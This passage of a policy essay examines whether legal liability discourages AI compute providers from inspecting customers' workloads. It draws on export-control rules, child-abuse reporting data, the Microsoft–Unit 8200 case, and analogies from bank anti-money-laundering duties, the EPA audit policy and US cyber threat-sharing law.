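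Cadence's staff knew who the customer was from dealing with it, so they did not need to examine how it used the software. Their attempts to hide the customer's name became evidence. If a compute provider's salespeople joked in a chat channel about a customer's real owner, those messages would probably become evidence too.

A company can also be liable without knowing about a violation. FedEx paid $500,000 in 2018 to settle allegations that it had helped customers violate the EAR by carrying 53 shipments. It then sued the Commerce Department, arguing that a carrier cannot aid a violation it does not know about, and that it could not police the millions of packages it handles each day. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022). Because Congress had sharply limited judicial review of export controls, the court asked only whether strict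 liability for aiding a violation plainly exceeded Commerce's powers, and held that it did not.

The FedEx decision is almost the reverse of *Taamneh*, where the Supreme Court required conscious and culpable participation before a supplier could be liable for aiding terrorism. Like a compute provider, FedEx serves many customers and does not normally open what they send. The decision would apply to a provider only if someone else had first broken the rules. Violating section 744.24 normally requires knowledge, but the violator might be a reseller that knew who was using the machines. BIS does not appear to have brought such a case against a cloud company. If it did, not knowing would be no defence, and the provider would have a reason to check its resellers as well as its direct customers.

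Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. These suspicions are unproven, but they show what a case about rented computing might involve. A case against Megaspeed's suppliers would presumably depend on what they knew, or chose not to ask, about who was behind the company and where the chips were running.

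### Objections to the rule

Several objections concern how the government made the rule. The government published it without first inviting comments, a procedure Johnson notes is often reserved for emergencies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A badly drafted threshold matters more here than in most regulations, because a provider that cannot tell whether it needs a licence may turn away every Chinese customer, including those the rule permits. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the text.

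Another complaint is that the government has not shown that more licensing will solve the problem. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five, and raises the question of whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have done as much. BIS answers that the old controls had a gap, because a Chinese company could rent the computing power of chips it was not allowed to buy. That is convincing for remote access, because before November enforcement could not have stopped a lawful lease. It is less convincing for smuggling, which was already illegal.

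Enforcement is also the weak point in using this rule to discourage ignorance. A front company can supply false ownership documents, and a provider that checks them honestly and is deceived has no knowledge. The rule then fails to stop the transaction, though it doesn't punish the provider for checking. If BIS has too few investigators to discover such fronts, careless providers will do as well as careful ones and spend less. BIS has partly addressed this by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to investigate where BIS cannot.

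The burden on companies is harder to judge. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, writes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which leaves firms to work out the details. A large cloud company already has staff who trace ownership. A small data centre in Thailand may not, and would have to follow a chain of holding companies through several countries' registers. Chip sellers are likely to press their customers to do this work, because the sellers' own liability depends on what they know about the data centre. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported that within a day of the rule's release Nvidia told customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

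China's Commerce Ministry has objected on different grounds and threatened countermeasures if the US acts unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Countermeasures could make things difficult for a provider with business in both countries, especially if China made it illegal to hand over the ownership information that BIS expects the provider to collect.

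### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 applies only when somebody exports or reexports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, although BIS describes it as covering data centres "wherever located". A Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside the section if the chips stay there, even though it gets the same computing power as it would from renting them in Norway.

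The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this directly. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted items, including through a cloud service, as well as their export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it appears still to be pending in the Senate.

The bill would give BIS a power and leave the details to later regulations, so its effect on whether providers examine workloads would depend on how BIS used that power. BIS could extend the existing approach to data centres in the US, which would require American providers to trace the ownership of their large domestic customers too. It could also make licences depend on what a customer trains, and a provider would then need to examine workloads to know whether it was complying. If BIS kept "knowledge" as the trigger for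 such a rule, provider ignorance would again be a problem, and a harder one to solve, because a provider can look up a customer's parent company but may be unable to read its code.

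## What providers do in practice: reports, contracts and incidents

The best record of how often companies look at what customers store is a clearinghouse's count of the companies' reports of child abuse material. Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires a company to report apparent child abuse material once it has actual knowledge of it. The law covers services that offer the public "computer storage or processing", so it probably applies to firms that rent out AI chips.

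Under the same section, companies do not have to search. A large company can be fined up to $1m for knowingly failing to report, but a company that never finds anything has no duty to report. A companion provision, section 2258B, protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports.

### Who finds child abuse material

Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report, but just over 300 did, and five of them filed more than 75% of the reports.

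Firms that rent out infrastructure file very few CyberTipline reports. The table combines the number of reports from each company, taken from NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024), with NCMEC's list (2024) of the notices it sent to companies in 2023 after victims or hotlines told it about abusive imagery.

| Company | Main business | Reports it filed | Notices it received |
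|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Social network | 17,838,422 | 115 |
| Google | Search, video, storage and cloud | 1,470,958 | 274 |
| Dropbox | File storage | 54,045 | 10 |
| Cloudflare | Website protection and delivery | 10,576 | 5,183 |
| Amazon, excluding Amazon Photos | Retail and cloud | 197 | 200 |
| DigitalOcean | Cloud | 80 | 156 |
| Linode | Cloud | 26 | 20 |
| OVH US | Cloud | 20 | 4 |

Facebook filed about 155,000 reports for every notice it received, while Amazon filed about one. A host that files roughly as many reports as it receives notices is probably finding little on its own. CoreWeave and Lambda, which specialise in renting out AI chips, do not appear among the companies that filed reports.

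NCMEC's *Data Insights* (2025) warns that these counts do not show how much abuse each company hosts. Facebook has billions of users who share pictures. DigitalOcean rents servers to businesses, and if one of them runs a photo app and finds an illegal image, the report may appear under the app's name. Counts from different years are also hard to compare. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety* explains that reports fell by 43% in 2024, to 20.5 million, partly because companies could bundle related incidents into one report.

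Encryption also lowers the counts, since a company cannot match an image it cannot read. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) found that services with end-to-end encryption could still detect a good deal of abuse through users' complaints and metadata. A private training cluster also has metadata, but its users are unlikely to complain.

Dropbox and DigitalOcean both store private files and are subject to the same reporting law, yet Dropbox filed almost 700 times as many reports, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Amazon is an even closer comparison because it runs both a consumer photo service and a business cloud. Amazon Photos compares uploads with a list of known images and has employees check the matches. It filed 25,497 reports in 2023. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business, instead sells scanning software that customers can run themselves.

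Amazon's figures for 2025 suggest that it still finds little outside its consumer services. Excluding its own AI training data, it filed about 22,100 reports, and Amazon Photos accounted for 21,437 images. Most of the remaining roughly 700 came from hotline notices, after which Amazon confirmed and reported 595 items. When a notice concerned an AWS customer, the customer resolved the problem without further intervention 91% of the time.

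### What Amazon found in AI training data

Amazon has searched its own training data much more thoroughly. Before training its models, it compared billions of items from the public web with known abuse images. In 2025 it found 1,098,047 possible matches, removed them all from the data and reported them to NCMEC.

In a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) said that a later human review had found 99.6% of the reports to be false positives and confirmed only 4,376. It withdrew the rest. Amazon had set its software to flag doubtful matches so that it would not miss anything.

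NCMEC had counted the reports as related to generative AI, and newspapers took them as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. The mistake misled the public for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* pointed out that, according to Amazon, none of the reports involved AI-generated material.

Police could not use the reports either, because they left out where the images had come from. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. That sounds as though Amazon was protecting itself by avoiding knowledge. Amazon's own explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its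 AI training data*, was more innocent. It said that the data came from third parties and that it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for useful reports. But Amazon later supplied web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them, so at least some of the missing information was available.

The scan shows that a company can check a very large training set for known illegal files. But a compute provider that used the same settings on customers' data would flag about 250 lawful items for every illegal one, so reporting every match automatically would produce mostly false reports. Human review would prevent most of them with a moderate amount of work. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per item, checking 1.1 million items would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. Reviewers would find the work distressing, and customers would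 have to accept a stranger looking at their data.

By looking, Amazon also drew criticism that companies filing no reports avoided. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into Amazon AI Services and seven other companies, which together had filed 81% of the 2025 reports. NCMEC's list of poor reporters includes only companies that filed more than 100 reports, so a cloud firm that filed 80 would not be on it. The pressure led to better reports, which NCMEC describes as "significantly improved" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. But the pressure gave companies that had never looked no reason to start.

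### What European hosts disclose

The DSA requires all but small hosts to publish a yearly report that separates the notices they receive from the moderation they do on their own initiative. Some infrastructure firms say they do not search. Akamai (2026), which stores and delivers content for other companies' websites, writes that it "is not required to engage in content moderation at its own initiative". Free, a French telecoms company, says it does no content moderation when it acts as a data host. Its file-transfer service received 33 notices in 2024.

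These two firms' reports suggest that Article 7's protection for voluntary searches has not persuaded them to search. This matches the earlier worked example's prediction for a provider with no other reason to look. But the firms may have decided that searching was not their job before considering liability. That seems likely for Free, which describes monitoring as the publisher's responsibility.

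### What happened when the law changed

Changes in the law offer a better test of the liability explanation than comparisons between companies.

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking that removed part of Section 230's immunity. Victims could now sue a website that had knowingly assisted trafficking, and running a website with the intent to promote prostitution became a federal crime. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had warned of a "moderator's dilemma", in which services would either moderate very thoroughly or stop moderating to avoid knowledge that could make them liable.

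The best-known services instead shut down parts of their sites. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within two days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk, and Reddit banned several forums about escorts and paid sex. Closing a section removes the liability but also lawful posts. A compute provider could similarly refuse to rent to image-generation start-ups.

FOSTA is a rough test for several reasons. Craigslist dropped its personal ads before the law took effect, under heavy political pressure, and the ads had earned it little money. The FBI also seized Backpage, the largest site for such ads, days before the president signed the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, so services had reacted to a legal risk that seldom led to a prosecution.

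A related lawsuit involved a supplier more like a compute provider. A woman who had been trafficked through Backpage as a child sued Salesforce, which had sold Backpage software for managing its customers. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states, let her claim proceed. It held that Section 230 did not protect Salesforce and that constructive knowledge could be enough for liability. Under that ruling, a supplier can still face such a claim if it avoids learning about a customer's business.

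In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement and raised the fines for failing to report. In 2025 trafficking reports rose by 323% and enticement reports by 158%, even though the Act might have led some companies to look less, since they now risked fines if they knew about these crimes and didn't report them. Much of the rise could have come from companies reporting what they already knew but previously didn't have to report.

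Microsoft, Google, Discord and X, by contrast, all filed fewer reports after the REPORT Act passed, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). Senator Blackburn asked them why. Bundling and encryption could each account for some of the fall, and a count of reports does not show whether a company had searched less.

The clearest effect came from EU privacy law, which did not depend on what companies knew. In December 2020, it began to prohibit messaging services from scanning for child abuse material. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until the temporary exception of 2021. Companies can respond quite differently to the same legal risk. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft said they would continue.

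The exception lapsed in April 2026. In July, the Council of the EU announced that the exception would return until April 2028, but would not cover certain end-to-end encrypted messages. If reports fell during the gap and recover afterwards, that would be further evidence that privacy law strongly affects how much content services examine.

There appear to be no published figures on whether hosts or cloud firms have changed their conduct since the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that knowledge alone does not create contributory copyright liability. A good test would compare how the same host treats copyright and trademark complaints before and after the decision, because *Cox* changed only the copyright rule. If the host became slower to act on copyright complaints but not trademark complaints, the change in liability would be the likely reason. A rise in voluntary copyright scans would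 suggest that the host had avoided scanning for fear of what it would learn, although *Cox* also gave it less reason to scan.

### What the contracts allow

Large compute providers promise not to routinely read customers' files, but they reserve some right to investigate. In the terms Lu reviewed in 2025, Amazon says it will not access or use customer content without the customer's consent, except to comply with the law. Its acceptable-use policy bans using AWS "for any illegal or fraudulent activity" and lets Amazon investigate suspected violations. Google may process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default.

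Under terms like Amazon's, the provider in the opening example could ask the customer about the unexplained training run. Its right to open the files is less clear, because training a model is not itself a violation. A credible tip about pirated books would give it a stronger basis for opening them.

Providers wrote these promises of secrecy themselves and could change them, so the contracts do not fully explain why providers don't examine workloads. But a provider that weakened its promise might lose customers who chose it because of it.

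The promises are weaker where a provider sells access to finished models. In 2025 Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on Azure described automatic screening of prompts and answers, with human review of some flagged material. Approved customers could opt out of the human review. Microsoft ran these models itself, and it did not promise similar screening of models that customers ran on rented machines.

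### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance data

A revealing public case of a large provider investigating a customer began with news reports. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They described a system built to collect up to a million calls an hour, with much of the data stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored.

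Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year, after employees protested. In May it said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the new reporting, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. The evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not accessed the ministry's content. Microsoft ended the unit's access to certain storage and AI services because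 its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued much of its other business with the Israeli military.

Microsoft's case shows that a provider can learn enough to act without opening a customer's files. Its staff and billing systems already had information about where the customer stored data and which services it bought. But storage invoices do not reveal that the files are recorded phone calls, and Microsoft did not act until journalists explained what its records might mean.

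The Microsoft case also shows how far a provider may go to avoid reading content. Microsoft faced public accusations of helping mass surveillance, and opening the files would have been the most direct way to check them, but it kept to its privacy commitments and left the files unopened. Legal liability was not the obvious reason for its restraint or its decision to act. The need to keep customers' trust better explains the restraint, while press coverage and employee protests had put the company under pressure to act.

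### Misuse that companies did detect

Companies find AI misuse more readily when they run the model. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image generator on Azure. The group had built software to get around the generator's safeguards and sold access to people who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Microsoft sued that December, obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and later named four of the alleged developers. It had strong reasons to investigate, because the group was using its services without the paying customers' permission.

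In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in its coding tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations, and it banned the accounts. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, but neither appears to have reported noticing the attacks. The prompts that exposed the group passed through Anthropic's software, and the attacks would have looked like ordinary inference to the firms supplying the chips.

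Compute providers look for misuse on rented machines when the misuse costs them money. Thieves often use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which leaves the provider arguing with the real customer about the bill. Google scans the memory of customers' virtual machines for mining software if they buy its security service, but the scan does not work on machines with confidential computing turned on. Customers therefore seem willing to accept a fairly intrusive examination when it protects them.

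### Other reasons not to look

Keeping customers' trust is probably the main reason providers hold back. It fits the gap between Amazon Photos and AWS, and Microsoft's refusal to open the files even under public pressure. AI developers have an extra reason to want secrecy, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models, and a start-up would not want a competitor's employees reading its training code. Looking is also risky for the provider, because a customer could accuse it of stealing trade secrets if its next model used a similar method.

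None of this explains why a provider would ignore metadata it already holds. Customers expect the provider to meter their power and count their chip-hours. If it does not use those readings to look for misuse, cost is a simpler explanation, because it would have to pay people to build the classifier and question the customers it flags.

Privacy and communications law can also stop providers from scanning messages, as the fall in European reports shows. In the United States, however, the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers' communications much more than what they may look at on their own systems, and it makes an exception for reports to NCMEC. American privacy law is therefore a fairly weak explanation for why a provider never examines workloads, though it better explains why one might not report what it finds.

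Lu mainly examines what the US government could require compute providers to do. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A company that scans files for its own reasons can pass what it finds to the police, but if it searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent, and the search may then need a warrant.

Courts have usually accepted companies' business reasons for scanning. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google had not acted for the government when it matched files against known abuse images, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. In another case, the court accepted Microsoft's explanation that abuse material could damage its reputation. Lu argues that compute providers could hardly claim a business reason of their own if a new law made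 them start inspecting training data.

The Fourth Amendment therefore gives lawmakers a reason to choose the kind of rule most likely to reward providers for not looking. A duty to report only what a provider already knows is constitutionally safer than a duty to search, but a provider can avoid it by staying ignorant. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers' training runs would probably not have turned providers into government agents, because it did not make them search.

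The same case law can push a provider that does examine workloads to learn more about them. When software flags a file and the police open it without a warrant, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that the police exceed the company's private search if no employee opened the file first. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have been more lenient. A provider that wants its reports to hold up in court everywhere should therefore have an employee open the file before reporting it. That check would also remove most of the doubt about whether the provider had actual knowledge.

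Usage metadata raises far fewer constitutional problems. Courts have long held that people have little expectation of privacy in business records such as dialled phone numbers, and Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way. Encrypted files would probably keep their constitutional protection. Courts have ruled inconsistently on terms of service, so a clause allowing inspection might not count as the customer's consent to a government search.

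Lu also considers the First Amendment, which restricts laws that compel speech. Requiring a provider to report a customer's name or chip-hours would probably be lawful, because these are plain facts. Requiring it to judge whether a model could assist cyberattacks would be riskier for the government, because that is partly an opinion. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech. This claim is more debatable, because several scholars think purely functional code should not count as speech here, and the courts never settled the question in Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone.

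These arguments limit what the government may demand, but a provider may still search voluntarily. They may make its lawyers cautious about working closely with the police, but they cannot explain why hosts in France or Germany do not search.

The November 2026 export rule should soon provide a useful comparison, because it rewards checks on customers' ownership but hardly any on their workloads. If providers begin checking ownership carefully by the February deadline and still make no use of their power readings, that would show that they respond to liability, but not that liability had stopped them from analysing the readings, since they may have had no reason to start.

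To test whether liability discourages examination, lawmakers or researchers would need to protect some providers from liability for what they found and leave others unprotected, while keeping contracts and prices the same. A provider could also offer customers a discount for agreeing to examination. If many accepted and the provider still didn't examine their workloads, customers' objections would no longer convincingly explain why.

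Internal documents would be more direct evidence. An email telling engineers to stop analysing workloads because the results might give the company knowledge that could make it liable would reveal the motive. Lawsuits sometimes uncover such messages, but this instruction would most likely come as legal advice, which a company can usually withhold.

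## What happened in banking, pollution control and cybersecurity

Nobody has yet tested how liability rules affect compute providers by changing the rules for some and comparing them with the rest. But in three other fields, the US government has tried to influence whether firms look for problems. Congress required banks to look, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered polluters lower penalties for looking, and a 2015 law protects companies that monitor their networks and share what they learn about attacks.

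### Banks have to look

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments require American banks to verify their customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A bank must file a suspicious-activity report if it knows, suspects or "has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal money. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence, and failing to monitor transactions is itself a violation.

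Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), customers also cannot sue a bank for reporting a possible violation to the authorities or for keeping that report secret. Courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The bank must refuse to hand over the report in a lawsuit. This reduces the problem Arlen identified, that a company's efforts to police itself produce evidence for its opponents, although plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying transaction records.

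The immunity covers a bank's report but not a failure to monitor transactions. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3bn in penalties, nearly all of it from TD Bank. Prosecutors said TD had left 92% of its transaction volume out of its automated monitoring for about six years.

Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They can also share suspicions with each other under a voluntary programme that protects them from liability. About 7,200 institutions had registered for it, but only 1.4% of the suspicious-activity reports mentioned it. The comparison is rough, because a bank may often have no reason to consult another, but it suggests that firms do much less when they are protected from liability without having a duty to act.

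FinCEN does not publish an overall figure for how many reports the authorities use. According to its data, investigators use the reports more often to support a case than to start one. In 2025, the main subject appeared in some kind of bank filing in 88.6% of the criminal investigations opened by the US tax agency, but only 11.7% of the agency's investigations began with a filing. People under investigation in five major FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports, or roughly 0.4% of the year's total. The 0.4% figure covers only one agency's cases, and a report can become useful years later.

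The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions whose systems had raised about 16 million alerts in 2017. Staff narrowed these down to about 640,000 reports. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how many reports were useful, because the institute wanted lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

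**High fines can make useful reports harder to find.** *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that is fined if the authorities discover money laundering it did not report, but is not fined for reporting an innocent customer. The authorities can see whether the bank filed a report, but not how strongly it suspected the customer.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, ten of which are money laundering. Checking them costs $20 each. The checks make 108 transfers look suspicious, including nine of the ten that are laundering, and 892 look normal, including the tenth. Each report costs $50 to file. The authorities investigate one unreported transfer in ten. What the bank does depends on the fine:

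| Fine for each case the bank missed | What the bank does | Reports filed | Reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $28,000 | Does not check | 0 | None |
| $28,000 to $446,000 | Reports transfers that look suspicious | 108 | 1 in 12 |
| Above $446,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

At the higher threshold, the bank's expected fine for the one case hidden among the normal-looking transfers is 10% × $446,000 = $44,600, the same as the cost of reporting all 892 of them. Above that threshold, reporting every transfer is cheaper than risking the fine. The authorities then learn nothing from a report, because every transfer has one. In Takáts's full model, where the authorities also choose how hard to investigate, they prosecute no more laundering when the bank reports everything than if it had never checked.

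Takáts suggested lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with good records, and a fee for each report. He also concluded that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The authorities investigate serious crimes harder, so a bank that misses one is already more likely to be caught.

His evidence came from the United States between 1996 and 2004. Fines and reports rose steeply, while federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". These national trends fit the model but do not establish the cause, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. In 2022, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still called over-reporting a crucial problem for money laundering rules.

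However, pressure on banks does not always produce useless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential Italian data to examine how banks' reporting changed after the authorities inspected them. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model if the pressure on Italian banks was still in the middle range, where a larger penalty does no harm.

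Banking shows that a duty backed by inspections and fines can make a whole industry examine its customers. A compute provider could trace a customer's owners much as a bank does, but it would find it harder to judge a workload from power readings alone. A provider that faced a large fine for missing a dangerous training run would be tempted to report every run it could not explain. These extra reports would matter less if the duty covered only very large leases. Few customers rent 20,000 chips, so the authorities could investigate every report about a lease of that size.

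### A discount for polluters that confess

American pollution rules are so complicated that a company may not know whether its factory complies until it conducts an audit. But an audit report is a written record of violations, which an unhappy employee might pass to a regulator. Companies told the EPA that this risk discouraged them from auditing, and the complaint about compute providers is much the same.

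The EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, explains that the policy reduces or eliminates penalties for violations that a company discovers in a documented audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. The reduction applies to the part of the fine normally based on the seriousness of the violation, and the EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

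More than 20 states went further, starting with Oregon in 1993. Some passed privilege laws, which keep audit reports out of court, some passed immunity laws, which waive penalties for violations that a company finds and reports, and some passed both. A privilege law protects the report but usually not the facts in it, so a regulator can still prove that a factory polluted a river by testing the water.

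**Why a discount may not work.** Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, pointed out that a regulator has to give companies a reason both to look for violations and to fix them. They found that the usual remedies don't adequately do both.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a factory has a hidden leak. An audit costs $10,000, repairing a leak costs $40,000, and the fine for a leak is $200,000. Inspectors would find a leak 20% of the time if the factory had not audited, and 60% of the time if an audit report existed. The factory's average costs are:

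- No audit: 50% × 20% × $200,000 = $20,000
- Audit and repair: $10,000 + (50% × $40,000) = $30,000
- Audit without repair: $10,000 + (50% × 60% × $200,000) = $70,000

The factory does not audit. If the state gives unconditional immunity to companies that audit, auditing without repairing costs only $10,000, so the factory audits but does not fix the leak. If the state gives immunity only to companies that make repairs, the factory again does not audit, because the audit and repair would cost $30,000 even without a fine.

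Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed making the fine depend on how hard the company had looked. If the fine doubled to $400,000 for companies that had not audited, staying ignorant would cost $40,000 and the factory would audit and repair. Doubling the chance of inspection would have the same effect. The regulator therefore has to keep inspecting, and Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted that self-auditing would save it much work. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), which modelled the Audit Policy itself, likewise found that self-policing reduces the cost of inspections but does not eliminate it.

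For a compute provider, a Good Samaritan clause is a kind of discount and has the same weakness.

Companies did use the Audit Policy, but *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations they disclosed were relatively minor compared with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that disclosing a significant violation was not in a company's financial interest. A company that had saved millions by not installing a filter would still have to pay back the savings and buy the filter. A more innocent possible explanation is that audits are best at finding problems like missing paperwork.

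*Corporate self policing and the environment* found a similar pattern. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations the authorities had discovered. The policy attracted large companies more than small ones. It was also more likely to prompt companies to disclose violations of reporting rules than the more serious violations of emission limits or permits.

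Using a comprehensive dataset on use of the Audit Policy, Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both legal protection and the prospect of an inspection therefore seem to have encouraged disclosure.

The comparison of 551 disclosing companies with 551 others found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, and concluded that the EPA could do relatively little to encourage it. However, the comparison could easily have missed an effect of inspections. The authorities had caught every company in the comparison group, so those companies had probably also received more attention than average from inspectors.

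**Whether compliance improved.** Stafford found that the EPA's policy and the state policies improved compliance among facilities that handle hazardous waste. According to *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short found that companies that promised to police themselves later complied better under certain conditions. In her work with Toffel on air pollution, companies were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them heavily, and less likely if they started with a poor record.

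These studies measure disclosures and violations because companies usually keep their audits private. They therefore do not directly show how many companies began auditing because of the policy, since some may have audited all along and only started reporting what they found.

Of the three fields, pollution control has the incentive most like the one compute providers face, because a company gets into trouble by discovering a problem. But a factory that finds a leak can repair it and keep operating, while a provider that finds a pirated dataset may have to give up the customer. The discount on penalties would therefore have to be worth more to the provider to have the same effect. EPA inspectors can also visit a factory and test its smoke. No agency regularly visits data centres to find out what customers are training, so a provider that stays silent has much less reason to expect to be found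 out.

### Protection for companies that watch for cyberattacks

Before 2015, a company that spotted an attack on its network had several reasons to keep quiet. Customers might sue it for monitoring their traffic, sharing information about the attack with competitors might violate antitrust law, and anything it told the government might become public. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove these obstacles.

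*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Act lets companies monitor their own systems, or another organisation's with its consent, and share signs of an attack with each other and with the government. The Act protects them from liability for doing so, and from antitrust claims. What they share is exempt from disclosure laws, but they must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

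Participation is voluntary, and the Act states that it creates no duty to warn anyone or act on a threat indicator that a company receives (a technical sign of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website). The EU's Good Samaritan clause lacks that protection, so a host still has to act on what it finds.

The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. It originally had a ten-year limit, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Congress has since kept it in force through short extensions.

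In July 2026 the House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to keep that provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any long extension unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an objection that has little to do with whether the Act works.

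**Evidence of an effect.** The government's main tool for exchanging this information is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that passes threat indicators between computers. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security counted its users in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
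|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout these years, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain why two-thirds of the outside participants left after 2020. The inspector general attributed the decline partly to the government not recruiting enough new participants. The totals also do not show how much companies in general were sharing. They collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant stopped contributing, and recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined and supplied more than 80% of the material.

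An earlier review by the same inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2022) found that the government had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information it shared. A company that receives millions of indicators without enough context has to work out which ones matter, so a programme can suffer from something like over-reporting even though nobody is fined for failing to report.

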